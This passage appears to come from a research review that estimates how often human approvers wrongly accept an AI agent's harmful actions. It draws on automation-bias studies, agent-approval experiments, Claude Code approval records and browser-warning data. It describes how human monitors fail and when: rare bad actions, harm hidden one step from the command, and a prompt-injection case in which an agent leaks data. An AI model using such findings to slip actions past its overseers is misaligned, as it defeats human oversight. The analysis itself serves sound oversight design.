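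For an approval gate, α therefore rises as the base rate π falls. A more careful agent still does less harm, but the gain is smaller than a fixed α would suggest. With Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates, reducing the base rate from 10% to 1% cuts the share of proposals that are both bad and accepted from 1.6% to 0.3%. This is a fivefold reduction, compared with tenfold if α were fixed.

The effect also causes many tests of approvers to underestimate α. To get enough bad actions to measure, an experimenter might make half of the requests bad, and then apply the measured α to an agent whose requests are bad only 1% of the time. If sensitivity is constant, the rise in misses from 7% to 30% corresponds to a threshold shift of about 0.95 standard deviations. The same shift would raise α from 16% to 48% and reduce β from 16% to 3% for an approver with a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold of 1. This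 shift is much larger than those attributed to time on task, though some of it is rational, since the best threshold also rises when bad actions become rarer.

The effect also appears in professional work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12% of the cancers.

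Fleck and Mitroff challenged the laboratory result in 2007. They argued that people who have answered "no target" hundreds of times sometimes press the key before they can stop themselves. In their experiment, the effect disappeared when searchers could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 that in harder searches, people still missed many rare targets when they had a correction key. A short delay in which an approver can withdraw an approval might therefore catch accidental key presses, but it won't help someone who never noticed the problem.

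Several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to get searchers to adopt a better threshold failed. Short bursts of retraining with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the improvement carried over into periods when targets were rare. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) restored detection by raising the reward for finding a target. A developer could copy the retraining by occasionally sending approvers batches of requests that include known bad actions. This would add review time, and it would lead to more false rejections if the approver became more suspicious of ordinary requests.

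### Professionals given faulty model advice

The students in the flight task had little training and nothing at stake. More recent experiments gave professionals wrong advice in their own field, and several used language models.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest losses of accuracy, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The very experienced radiologists lost the least accuracy, but they still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

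In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper division by experience. Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a one-line interpretation. Each estimate had a right and a wrong version, and each resident saw one of them. Early-stage residents chose the right management far less often when the estimate was wrong, while advanced residents hardly changed. In the cancer cases, early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

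| Participants | Right with correct advice | Right with wrong advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Students with a flight aid (Skitka) | 94% | 35% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 80% | 20% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 82% | 46% |
| Early-stage residents (Atman and colleagues) | 77% | 45% |
| Advanced residents (Atman and colleagues) | 91% | 89% |

Experience alone probably doesn't explain why Atman and colleagues' advanced residents did so much better than Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced readers. The residents read written findings, which a trained person could compare directly with the AI's estimate, whereas the radiologists had to interpret images. The wrong estimates the residents saw were also off by at least 33 percentage points and made up half of the total, so a knowledgeable reader would soon have become suspicious. With only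 ten residents in each group, the exact figures are uncertain.

Neither experiment tested the same people on the same cases without advice, so the gap between the two columns combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) studied 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosing skin conditions with AI help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. On those figures, lay people gain on average only if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong.

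Physicians did worse with faulty advice in a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% of each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received sound recommendations for all six cases, while the other received recommendations with serious planted errors in three. The first group averaged about 85% on diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the second group scored about 24 percentage points lower on the other three cases.

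Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4's real errors. The study randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help, with a bare diagnosis, with a list of five possible diagnoses, or with a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis as their own in 25% to 31% of cases with the bare diagnosis, and in 30% with the explanation. With the list, they gave its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases.

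Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that these explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but the evidence is weak. Radiologists who saw the explanation were not noticeably less likely to adopt a wrong diagnosis than those who saw only the answer. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its steps, in 80% of cases rather than 75%. In cases where all three formats were right or all were wrong, the explanation had no significant advantage, though the researchers' regression, which adjusted for whether the model was right, still favoured it.

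### What reduces the bias

Telling students to check the automated aid had little effect in a second flight experiment. Skitka assigned 144 students to work alone or in pairs and varied their training and the display. With ordinary training, which mentioned that they could verify the aid's instructions, students followed 64% of the wrong ones. Those told that they must verify every instruction followed 55%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no significant difference either.

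Training about the bias itself worked better. Students who had learned about errors of omission and commission, and how to avoid them, still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and the training did not reduce errors of omission. General teaching about AI may not be enough, since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all taken the 20-hour course.

A second person did not significantly reduce either kind of error. Averaged over all conditions, crews followed 54% of the wrong instructions. If two people had checked independently and each had missed 54%, only 29% would have got past both. In each pair, one person flew the aircraft while the other monitored and did arithmetic. Two approvers who both have other work may give similarly little protection.

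The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect from telling some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance. Pilots who felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. In a later experiment with students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reduced both kinds of error by making participants accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Holding approvers accountable could also make them more likely to refuse anything doubtful, which would raise β.

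Another approach is to have people decide before they see the advice. In Xu and colleagues' study, people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion first or second. Seeing the AI's opinion first can therefore increase deference and still improve results, if the AI is good enough. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, such as asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance among 199 participants, who gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

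At an approval gate, deciding first would mean that the approver writes down what the agent should do before seeing its request. Doing this for every action would defeat much of the purpose of delegating, but it might be acceptable for a few irreversible ones.

People have less work to do when doubtful advice is pointed out to them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

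The trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped. The traffic light is more likely to have helped, because it marked which recommendations physicians should doubt. However, it requires three extra model judgements per case and fails when all three models miss the same error. Using it at a gate would amount to combining a person with several model approvers.

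### From judgement to permission

Most participants in these experiments had to give their own answer, using the machine's as one input. An approver only decides whether an agent's action may go ahead, so the numbers have to be interpreted differently for approvers.

Accuracy with wrong advice tends to understate the catch rate, because an approver only needs to notice that something is wrong, while a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one. Some of the wrong answers in the table may come from people who distrusted the advice and then made a different mistake. Skitka's 65% and the rates at which radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study adopted wrong diagnoses are closer to α because they measure agreement with the machine. Even so, a radiologist may have reached the same wrong diagnosis independently.

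Other differences make an approver's task harder. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and doctors have years of training in the decisions they make. A user who delegates a task to an agent may not know how to do it, and the approval prompt may be hard to understand. Ignoring the flight aid's instruction also had no penalty for the students, whereas rejecting an agent's request stops the work. That probably makes approvers' threshold more lenient, but none of these experiments measured this effect.

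The effects of divided attention and rare errors seem most likely to carry over to approvers, since neither depends on the person producing an answer. In the experiments on advice, between 12% and 50% of the machine's outputs were wrong. If an agent's bad actions are much rarer than that, its approvers may miss a larger share of them than the participants did. A simulation can allow for this by moving the threshold t as π changes while keeping the sensitivity d′ fixed.

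## Experiments on people approving the actions of AI agents

Several recent experiments have had people oversee an agent that sometimes does something wrong, so they measure α more directly than research on aircraft gauges or mammograms. For dangerous commands alone, their estimates of α range from 12% to 86%. Each estimate is specific to the kind of bad action and the conditions tested.

### One dangerous command in a long session

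Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest controlled experiment. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study in a test environment, where they answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

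Testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), so α is 86.4%, plus or minus about two percentage points of sampling error. Anthropic's model approver blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had rejected. The other cells of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
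| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A gate that required both a tester and the model to accept a command would have let 110 through, compared with 116 for the model alone. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were less likely to catch the commands that the model missed.

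The test environment probably raised α, because testers had no files of their own to lose and many people would assume that a study won't let them do real damage. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made testers more careful, so the net effect is uncertain.

Planting only one command per tester kept bad actions rare and meant that no earlier example had made testers more wary. But it also makes it impossible to tell whether all testers had the same 86% chance of approving, or whether a seventh of them read every prompt and the rest read none. In a simulation, an approver would accept all ten of an agent's bad actions 23% of the time if everyone has the same α and errors are independent, but 86% of the time if the same people always miss them.

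Testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. If approval fatigue caused the drop, it corresponds to a threshold shift of about 0.7 standard deviations, more than three times the shift among the English mammogram readers. However, each tester made only one recorded decision, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised the position of the planted command. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the people who click through prompts fastest.

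Even if we take the fatigue effect at face value, it explains few of the errors, because α was already 83% early in the session. Most of the errors probably came from rubber-stamping.

Anthropic also gives no false-reject rate for the testers, so we don't know how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones. If they rejected 3% of harmless prompts, about the share of all permission prompts that Claude Code users reject, their sensitivity was about 0.8. If they rejected 13.6% of harmless prompts, it was zero.

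The company has an interest in the result, which it published to explain why its model approver was becoming the default. It doesn't say how many different commands it used or how it chose them. Choosing commands that suited the model approver would inflate the 89%, though it wouldn't necessarily make people approve more. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the model approver is better than constantly asking people, but wants independent confirmation of the company's related claims about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. The testers' 13.6% also needs replication, because it is much lower than the catch rates in other experiments.

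### The same danger when approvers expect it

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The game recorded 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them.

| Type of command | False-accept rate α |
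|---|---:|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Making a lasting change, such as adding a scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored credentials | 35.0% |

Players missed 12% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers missed 86% of commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous. If both groups were equally good at recognising danger, their thresholds for rejecting a command differed by 2.3 standard deviations. In Wolfe and colleagues' luggage searches, rarity shifted the threshold by only 0.95 standard deviations, so rarity probably explains less than half of the gap.

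Divided attention may explain much of the rest. The players only had to judge commands, whereas the testers were trying to get coding work done. If the testers did as well as the players on the prompts they read, and approved all the prompts they didn't read, they would have had to leave about 85% of prompts unread to produce an α of 86%. That is more than the 65% or so of instructions that Skitka's students seem to have left unchecked.

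The players had lower miss rates but also rejected many harmless requests, so an agent at work would get little done with them as approvers. For example, they blocked 45% of requests to clear out old build files and 59% of requests to switch to an internal source of software packages. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

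The players were also an informal sample of people who chose to play the game. They were in a hurry, and a mistake froze the game for a couple of seconds. The comparisons between types of command are more reliable than the absolute rates, because the same sort of people faced every type under the same conditions.

### Harm that the command doesn't show

The command that players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project's settings list under that name. Players approved it 65% of the time, even though the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that this script sent data to an outside server. Across three commands of this kind, where the harm was one step away from the command but the evidence was on the screen, α was 53%, compared with 28% for the other attempts to send data out or run untrusted code.

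The problem also occurs outside games. Of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, 31 involved approval prompts that showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the harm often depended on earlier steps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious instruction in a document leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the request itself doesn't reveal the violation.

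Each of the 80 participants judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. A quarter of participants saw a short description of the action, and the other groups saw progressively more. The sensitivities in the table follow from the two error rates.

| What participants saw | α | β | Sensitivity d′ | Median time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 1.4 | 23 s |
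| Details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 1.8 | 33 s |

More information helped participants tell good requests from bad ones, and also made them somewhat more likely to reject requests. Linking the steps lowered α by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment compared with the full log, but with 20 people per group this benefit is uncertain (95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8). Linking made no difference when the violation involved a dependency across several steps, as participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each display.

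These participants had volunteered to spend about 20 minutes reviewing requests. A better display would be much less help to someone who approves most prompts without reading them.

### Actions that go beyond the request

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied bad actions that are not attacks, in which an assistant does more than its user asked for. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven exceeded the request, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

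One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Condition | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | α |
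|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Per-action approval | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.4% |
| Model review | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 60.4% |

The model referred all seven excess actions to the participants, so the 46.1% is also a human error rate. Excess actions made up 7 of the 10 prompts in that condition, compared with 7 of 18 under per-action approval, but the higher share didn't make participants stricter. Under per-action approval, participants let 94% of the necessary actions run, so β was about 6% and sensitivity about 1.8.

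Standing rules did worst because participants set most of them, 114 of 140, to "ask", which left the decision until the action came up. Of the 245 excess actions that the group faced, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the participant. Participants then approved 133 of those 199, or 67%, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Of the 148 excess actions that ran, participants had approved 133 by hand.

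If participants in the standing-rules condition had rejected the 199 actions at the same rate as the per-action group, that condition would have blocked 61% of excess actions, slightly more than per-action approval did. The 20-point deficit therefore comes from participants' greater readiness to approve actions when prompted, not from the rules themselves.

Selection could be part of the reason. People who strongly objected to an action could rule it out with "never", so the remaining prompts went to more permissive people. But selection can't explain all of it. At the per-action group's rate, participants would have approved about 99 of the 245 actions. Even if all 99 had been among the 199 that came back as prompts, the approval rate would have been 50%, not 67%.

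Perhaps people who had written a rule felt they had already dealt with the risk, and took a prompt as a sign that the rule was working. This can't be tested with Yan's data, but participants in all three conditions reported feeling in control. Some also changed their minds. Participants approved 24 of the 56 prompted actions that, before the task, they had said the assistant should never take.

Assignment was not fully random, since Yan put all the later recruits on standing rules. But among the 94 people in the initial randomised group, the deficit was even larger, at 25 points.

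The label "excess" also overstates the harm, because the study measures how often people approve actions they didn't ask for, and only some of those are harmful. Under per-action approval, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which many people would welcome. Without that action, α falls from 40% to 32%. Some participants may also have wanted the $12 travel insurance.

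### Mistakes in finished work

Approvers also review completed work, where they may miss errors that nobody has flagged. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent that wrote the solutions. Two of the six solutions were correct, two contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch, and two visibly failed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

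When a check failed, a comment pointed to the problem, and participants couldn't move on until the checks passed, so visible failures were hard to overlook. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%), which gives an α of 61%. They recognised another four but didn't manage to fix them, and counting those as caught lowers α to 55%.

Inattention doesn't explain most of these misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but their extra checks often could not have exposed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, but misread it in five of those. In signal-detection terms, participants lacked sensitivity, so urging people to be stricter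 would probably cause more false rejections without finding many more defects.

Participants were also confident when they were wrong. For 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix, they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was about the same for fixed and unfixed defects, so asking approvers how sure they are would be a poor way to choose which approvals need a second look. Time was a better guide, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

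Detection rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. A visible failure may also have made people more alert for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. The 1 of 11 comes from only six people, so a simulation shouldn't rely on it. The pattern is still a reason to test an approver whose α drops after a visible error and soon returns to its old level.

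Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people reading a verbose list of an agent's steps missed small but consequential mistakes. According to Hossain and colleagues, a redesigned display in that research helped people find errors faster but gave them more false confidence.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

A website can also cause an agent's bad action. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 16 kinds of dark pattern, interface designs that push users into choices against their interests. Some participants used the websites themselves, while others watched an agent use them and could step in at any time.

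| Dark pattern | Avoided, person alone | Avoided, person supervising |
|---|---:|---:|
| False urgency | 100% | 100% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

On average, people avoided the 16 patterns 72% of the time when alone and 85% when supervising. Tang and colleagues describe supervision as better in 14 of 16 tasks, but in their table, avoidance rose in ten, stayed the same in four and fell in two. Each rate is based on few participants, so differences between individual patterns could easily be due to chance.

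Supervisors often avoided manipulation by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This keeps α down but probably raises β, which the study didn't measure. Supervisors also noticed manipulation less often than people working alone, reporting none in 66% of cases compared with 59%. Several said they had looked only at the item or tab the agent had chosen.

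The share of patterns that supervisors failed to avoid is closer to a minimum for α than to α itself, because the agent sometimes avoids a pattern without help. For example, if the agent alone would have fallen for half of the patterns and the team fell for a quarter, the supervisor missed half of the agent's errors.

### Expertise and stakes

Differences in expertise can't explain the order of the estimates. Anthropic's testers, whom it describes as paid developers, had the highest α, while Yan's participants, who had no software background, approved 40% of excess actions. Skill can still matter a great deal within a single experiment. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference.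 Skill seems to help people who are already examining the work, but it can't help them judge a prompt they haven't read.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, found no advantage for technical specialists when nothing prompted them to look for trouble. The 303 participants completed everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. Of those who had seen only a general disclaimer, 8.6% later reported noticing something odd. The rate was 6.8% among specialists and 9.6% among other users, a difference that could be chance. When an alert interrupted the work at a suspicious output, 25% noticed something. Some people who noticed may still have accepted the result, so these figures can't be read directly as catch rates.

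The evidence on stakes is thin, because none of the experiments exposed participants to a serious loss. Participants in Li and colleagues' study rated an attack on a medical report as the most severe of nine, but only 7.3% noticed it. In the study of manipulative websites, however, people almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, for instance before placing an order. One programmer in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem worth much effort. Approvers may well do better when they can see that their own money or files are at risk, but an experiment would have to vary the stakes to show by how much.

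### False-accept rates for a simulation

The table gives ranges of α for two situations. In the first, the reviewer expects trouble and has nothing else to do, and at least a third of the requests are bad. These ranges are rounded from the measured rates, with some allowance for small samples. For manipulative websites, the range covers the three patterns that supervisors failed to avoid at least half the time.

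The second situation is a busy user who meets a bad action perhaps once in a hundred requests. Only Anthropic's experiment resembles it, so most of that column is extrapolation. The lower end of each range comes from taking the lower end for the expectant reviewer and applying the threshold shift of 0.95 from the luggage searches. The upper ends use the 95% miss rate that Anthropic found after 50 or more prompts, since a harm that is harder to see should be missed at least as often as a clearly dangerous command.

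Where possible, a simulation should take β from the same conditions as α. That gives a β of about 6% for Yan's per-action approval and 8% to 14% for Hossain and colleagues' displays. Nobody has measured β alongside α for the busy user, so several values from 1% upwards are worth trying.

| Kind of bad action | Main source | α, expectant reviewer | α, busy user and rare bad actions |
|---|---|---:|---:|
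| Plainly destructive command | Wauters; Anthropic | 10–20% | 40–95% |
| Command that visibly exposes credentials or sends data out | Wauters | 25–40% | 60–95% |
| Harm hidden in a script or in earlier steps | Wauters; Hossain and colleagues | 45–65% | 80–95% |
| Harm from earlier steps, with the evidence displayed | Hossain and colleagues | 20–40% | 55–95% |
| Everyday action beyond the request | Yan | 30–65% | 65–95% |
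| Silent defect in finished code | Dissanayake and colleagues | 50–75% | 80–95% |
| Hidden terms, forced disclosure or forced registration on a website | Tang and colleagues | 50–75% | 80–95% |

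## Approval records from systems in use

Approval records from everyday use cover real work, with its stakes and fatigue, but they rarely show which approvals were mistakes. In an experiment, the researchers know which actions were bad because they planted them.

### What Claude Code users approve

In its early 2026 account of auto mode, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the kinds of action that triggered prompts may have changed. Anthropic doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

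Users reject 39% of plans, the outlines of intended work that the agent presents before it starts. This is a much higher rate than for permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many users click through those by reflex but scrutinise plans. The contrast shows that users are willing to say no, but a plan is a draft, and rejecting one can be a way to ask for changes.

People also refuse many of the prompts that interrupt them. *"Shhh...be Quiet!" Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* (2021) reports that Chrome users granted 10% of websites' requests to send notifications on desktop computers and 21% on Android. *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (2024) surveyed 25,706 Chrome users about such prompts, and most gave a rational reason for their decision. Approval rates therefore depend heavily on what the prompt asks for, and a developer usually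 wants the agent's command to run.

The 97% also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands through automatically. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Rules that broad cover nearly half of active users if these are percentages of all active users, or about 24% if they are percentages of the users with rules. 62% of users have at some point bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, says that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users grant more autonomy.

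The gate covers fewer actions when some sessions run without approval prompts. Suppose users catch half of the bad actions they are asked about, and bad actions are equally common in all sessions. If prompts are off in a quarter of sessions, 62.5% of bad actions run, compared with 50% when prompts are on in every session.

Rules that save an approval also change the approval rate. Akhawe and Felt's study of browser security warnings, *Alice in Warningland* (2013), gives the example of someone who leaves one suspicious website but visits another nine times. If the browser saves the exception, the person sees two warnings and clicks through 50% of them, but if it warns every time, they see ten and click through 90%. Claude Code's allow-rules similarly remove prompts that users would have approved, so without them the approval rate would probably be higher than 97%.

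### Why an approval rate does not reveal α

If A is the share of prompts that approvers accept, then

A = (1 − π)(1 − β) + πα.

This is one equation with three unknowns. Even if we knew that 0.5% of the actions were bad, a 97% approval rate would fit any value of α.

| False-accept rate α | False-reject rate β | Share of rejected actions that are bad | Bad actions run per 100,000 prompts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
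| 0% | 2.5% | 16.7% | 0 |
| 50% | 2.8% | 8.3% | 250 |
| 86% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 430 |
| 100% | 3.0% | 0% | 500 |

These approvers all have the same approval rate because bad actions are too rare to affect the total much.

The approval rate limits the catch rate more tightly when bad actions are common. Approvers cannot catch more bad actions than they reject in total, so the catch rate is at most (1 − A)/π, where A is the approval rate and π is the base rate of bad actions. If approvers reject 3% of all actions, they catch at most 30% of the bad ones when the base rate is 10%, and at most 75% when it is 4%. At a base rate of 3% or lower, the approval rate sets no limit. Nobody has published a base rate for the actions Claude Code asks users to approve.

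By the same reasoning, β is at most (1 − A)/(1 − π), or about 3% when bad actions are rare. A simulation of ordinary Claude Code users should therefore keep their average β at or below about 3%. The players in Wauters' game, who blocked about half of some harmless commands, are a poor source for this number.

### Finding the approver's mistakes

One remedy is to plant requests known to be bad, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. Another is to have experts review a sample of past decisions. If they judge that a share v of the approved actions and a share s of the rejected ones were bad, then

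α = Av / [Av + (1 − A)s].

Suppose reviewers find 5 bad actions among 1,000 approved ones and 20 among 200 rejected ones. With A = 97%, α is about 62%. But by chance, the reviewers could easily have found two or eleven bad actions among the approved ones instead of five, so the uncertainty range for α is roughly 34% to 79%. Narrowing that range would take thousands of reviews, because bad actions are rare among approved ones.

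How cases are selected also matters. For one of its tests of auto mode, Anthropic collected 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. In each case, an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The collection is a reasonable test for a model approver, but it would make the employees look more careful than they were, because the bad actions they missed could be included only if someone noticed them later.

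Hospitals have done this kind of review. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) studied drug alerts in a Seoul hospital's emergency department. The software warned physicians about a dose or a patient's age or kidney function, but they could go ahead with an order without responding. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the patient records behind 382 alerts. In approval-gate terms, going ahead is accepting, and an order that triggered a valid alert is a bad action.

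| | Physician kept the order | Physician changed the order | Undecided | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid alerts | 15 | 13 | 0 | 28 |
| Invalid alerts | 340 | 8 | 6 | 354 |
| Total | 355 | 21 | 6 | 382 |

Physicians overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and the panel judged 92.4% of their responses appropriate. Yet the physicians overrode 15 of the 28 valid alerts, which gives an α of 54%. Even with the base rate of valid alerts known, the override rate alone would have been consistent with any α from about 4% to 100%.

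The 54% is rough because it comes from 28 valid alerts (95% interval about 36% to 70%) and the panel members agreed only moderately on which alerts were valid (kappa 0.47). Park and colleagues also sampled only the 20 medication alerts that physicians overrode most often, and took similar numbers of cases that the log recorded as overridden and not overridden, so the results don't describe the hospital's alerts as a whole.

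In this study, a later reversal was also a good sign that the alert had been wrong. The log shows that physicians changed 182 of the 382 orders after the alert. But Park and colleagues counted an alert as overridden if the physician placed the same order again within 48 hours, and their totals imply that this happened in 155 of the 182 cases. Physicians reinstated 154 of the 168 orders they had dropped after an invalid alert, but only 1 of the 14 they had dropped after a valid one. However, seeing what the physician eventually did may have influenced the panel.

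The equivalent for an agent would be a command that the user rejects but later approves or runs by hand, which would suggest a false rejection. If the user soon undoes a command's effects, that would suggest a false acceptance, but this signal misses damage that users never notice or cannot undo. Among Zhong and colleagues' reports of file misuse in which the user's awareness was known, about 10% of users noticed the harm only later and 8% remained unaware of it. The true shares are probably higher, since people rarely report damage they haven't noticed.

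Decision times are weaker evidence of a mistake. When Chrome warned about a website's security certificate, 47% of the users who clicked through had decided within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left had decided within 3.5 seconds. Akhawe and Felt infer that people who click through often think less about the decision. But someone who recognises a familiar false alarm can be quick and right. If an approval comes faster than anyone could read the command, the approver didn't read it, but the command may still have been safe.

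### When nearly every warning is right

The identification problem does not arise for browser warnings about malicious sites, because their base rate is known. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome in 2013. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, so π is close to 1 and the share of users who clicked through is close to α.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
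|---|---:|---:|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer, the most common type, and 57% of those about an expired certificate. They also clicked through the untrusted-issuer warnings fastest. Fatigue could explain this, but so could a higher share of false warnings among the most common type. The certificate figures are not estimates of α, because a badly configured but harmless website triggers the same warning as an attack.

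The malware and phishing rates are far below the 86% for Anthropic's testers. A full-page warning discourages the user from continuing, whereas a permission prompt is worded neutrally, and leaving a website is usually less disruptive than stopping an agent's work. The low-prevalence effect probably also contributes, since nearly every browser warning is correct and most permission prompts concern harmless commands. A gate that interrupts only when an action is likely to be bad might therefore get more careful decisions, though we can't tell from browser records how much more careful.

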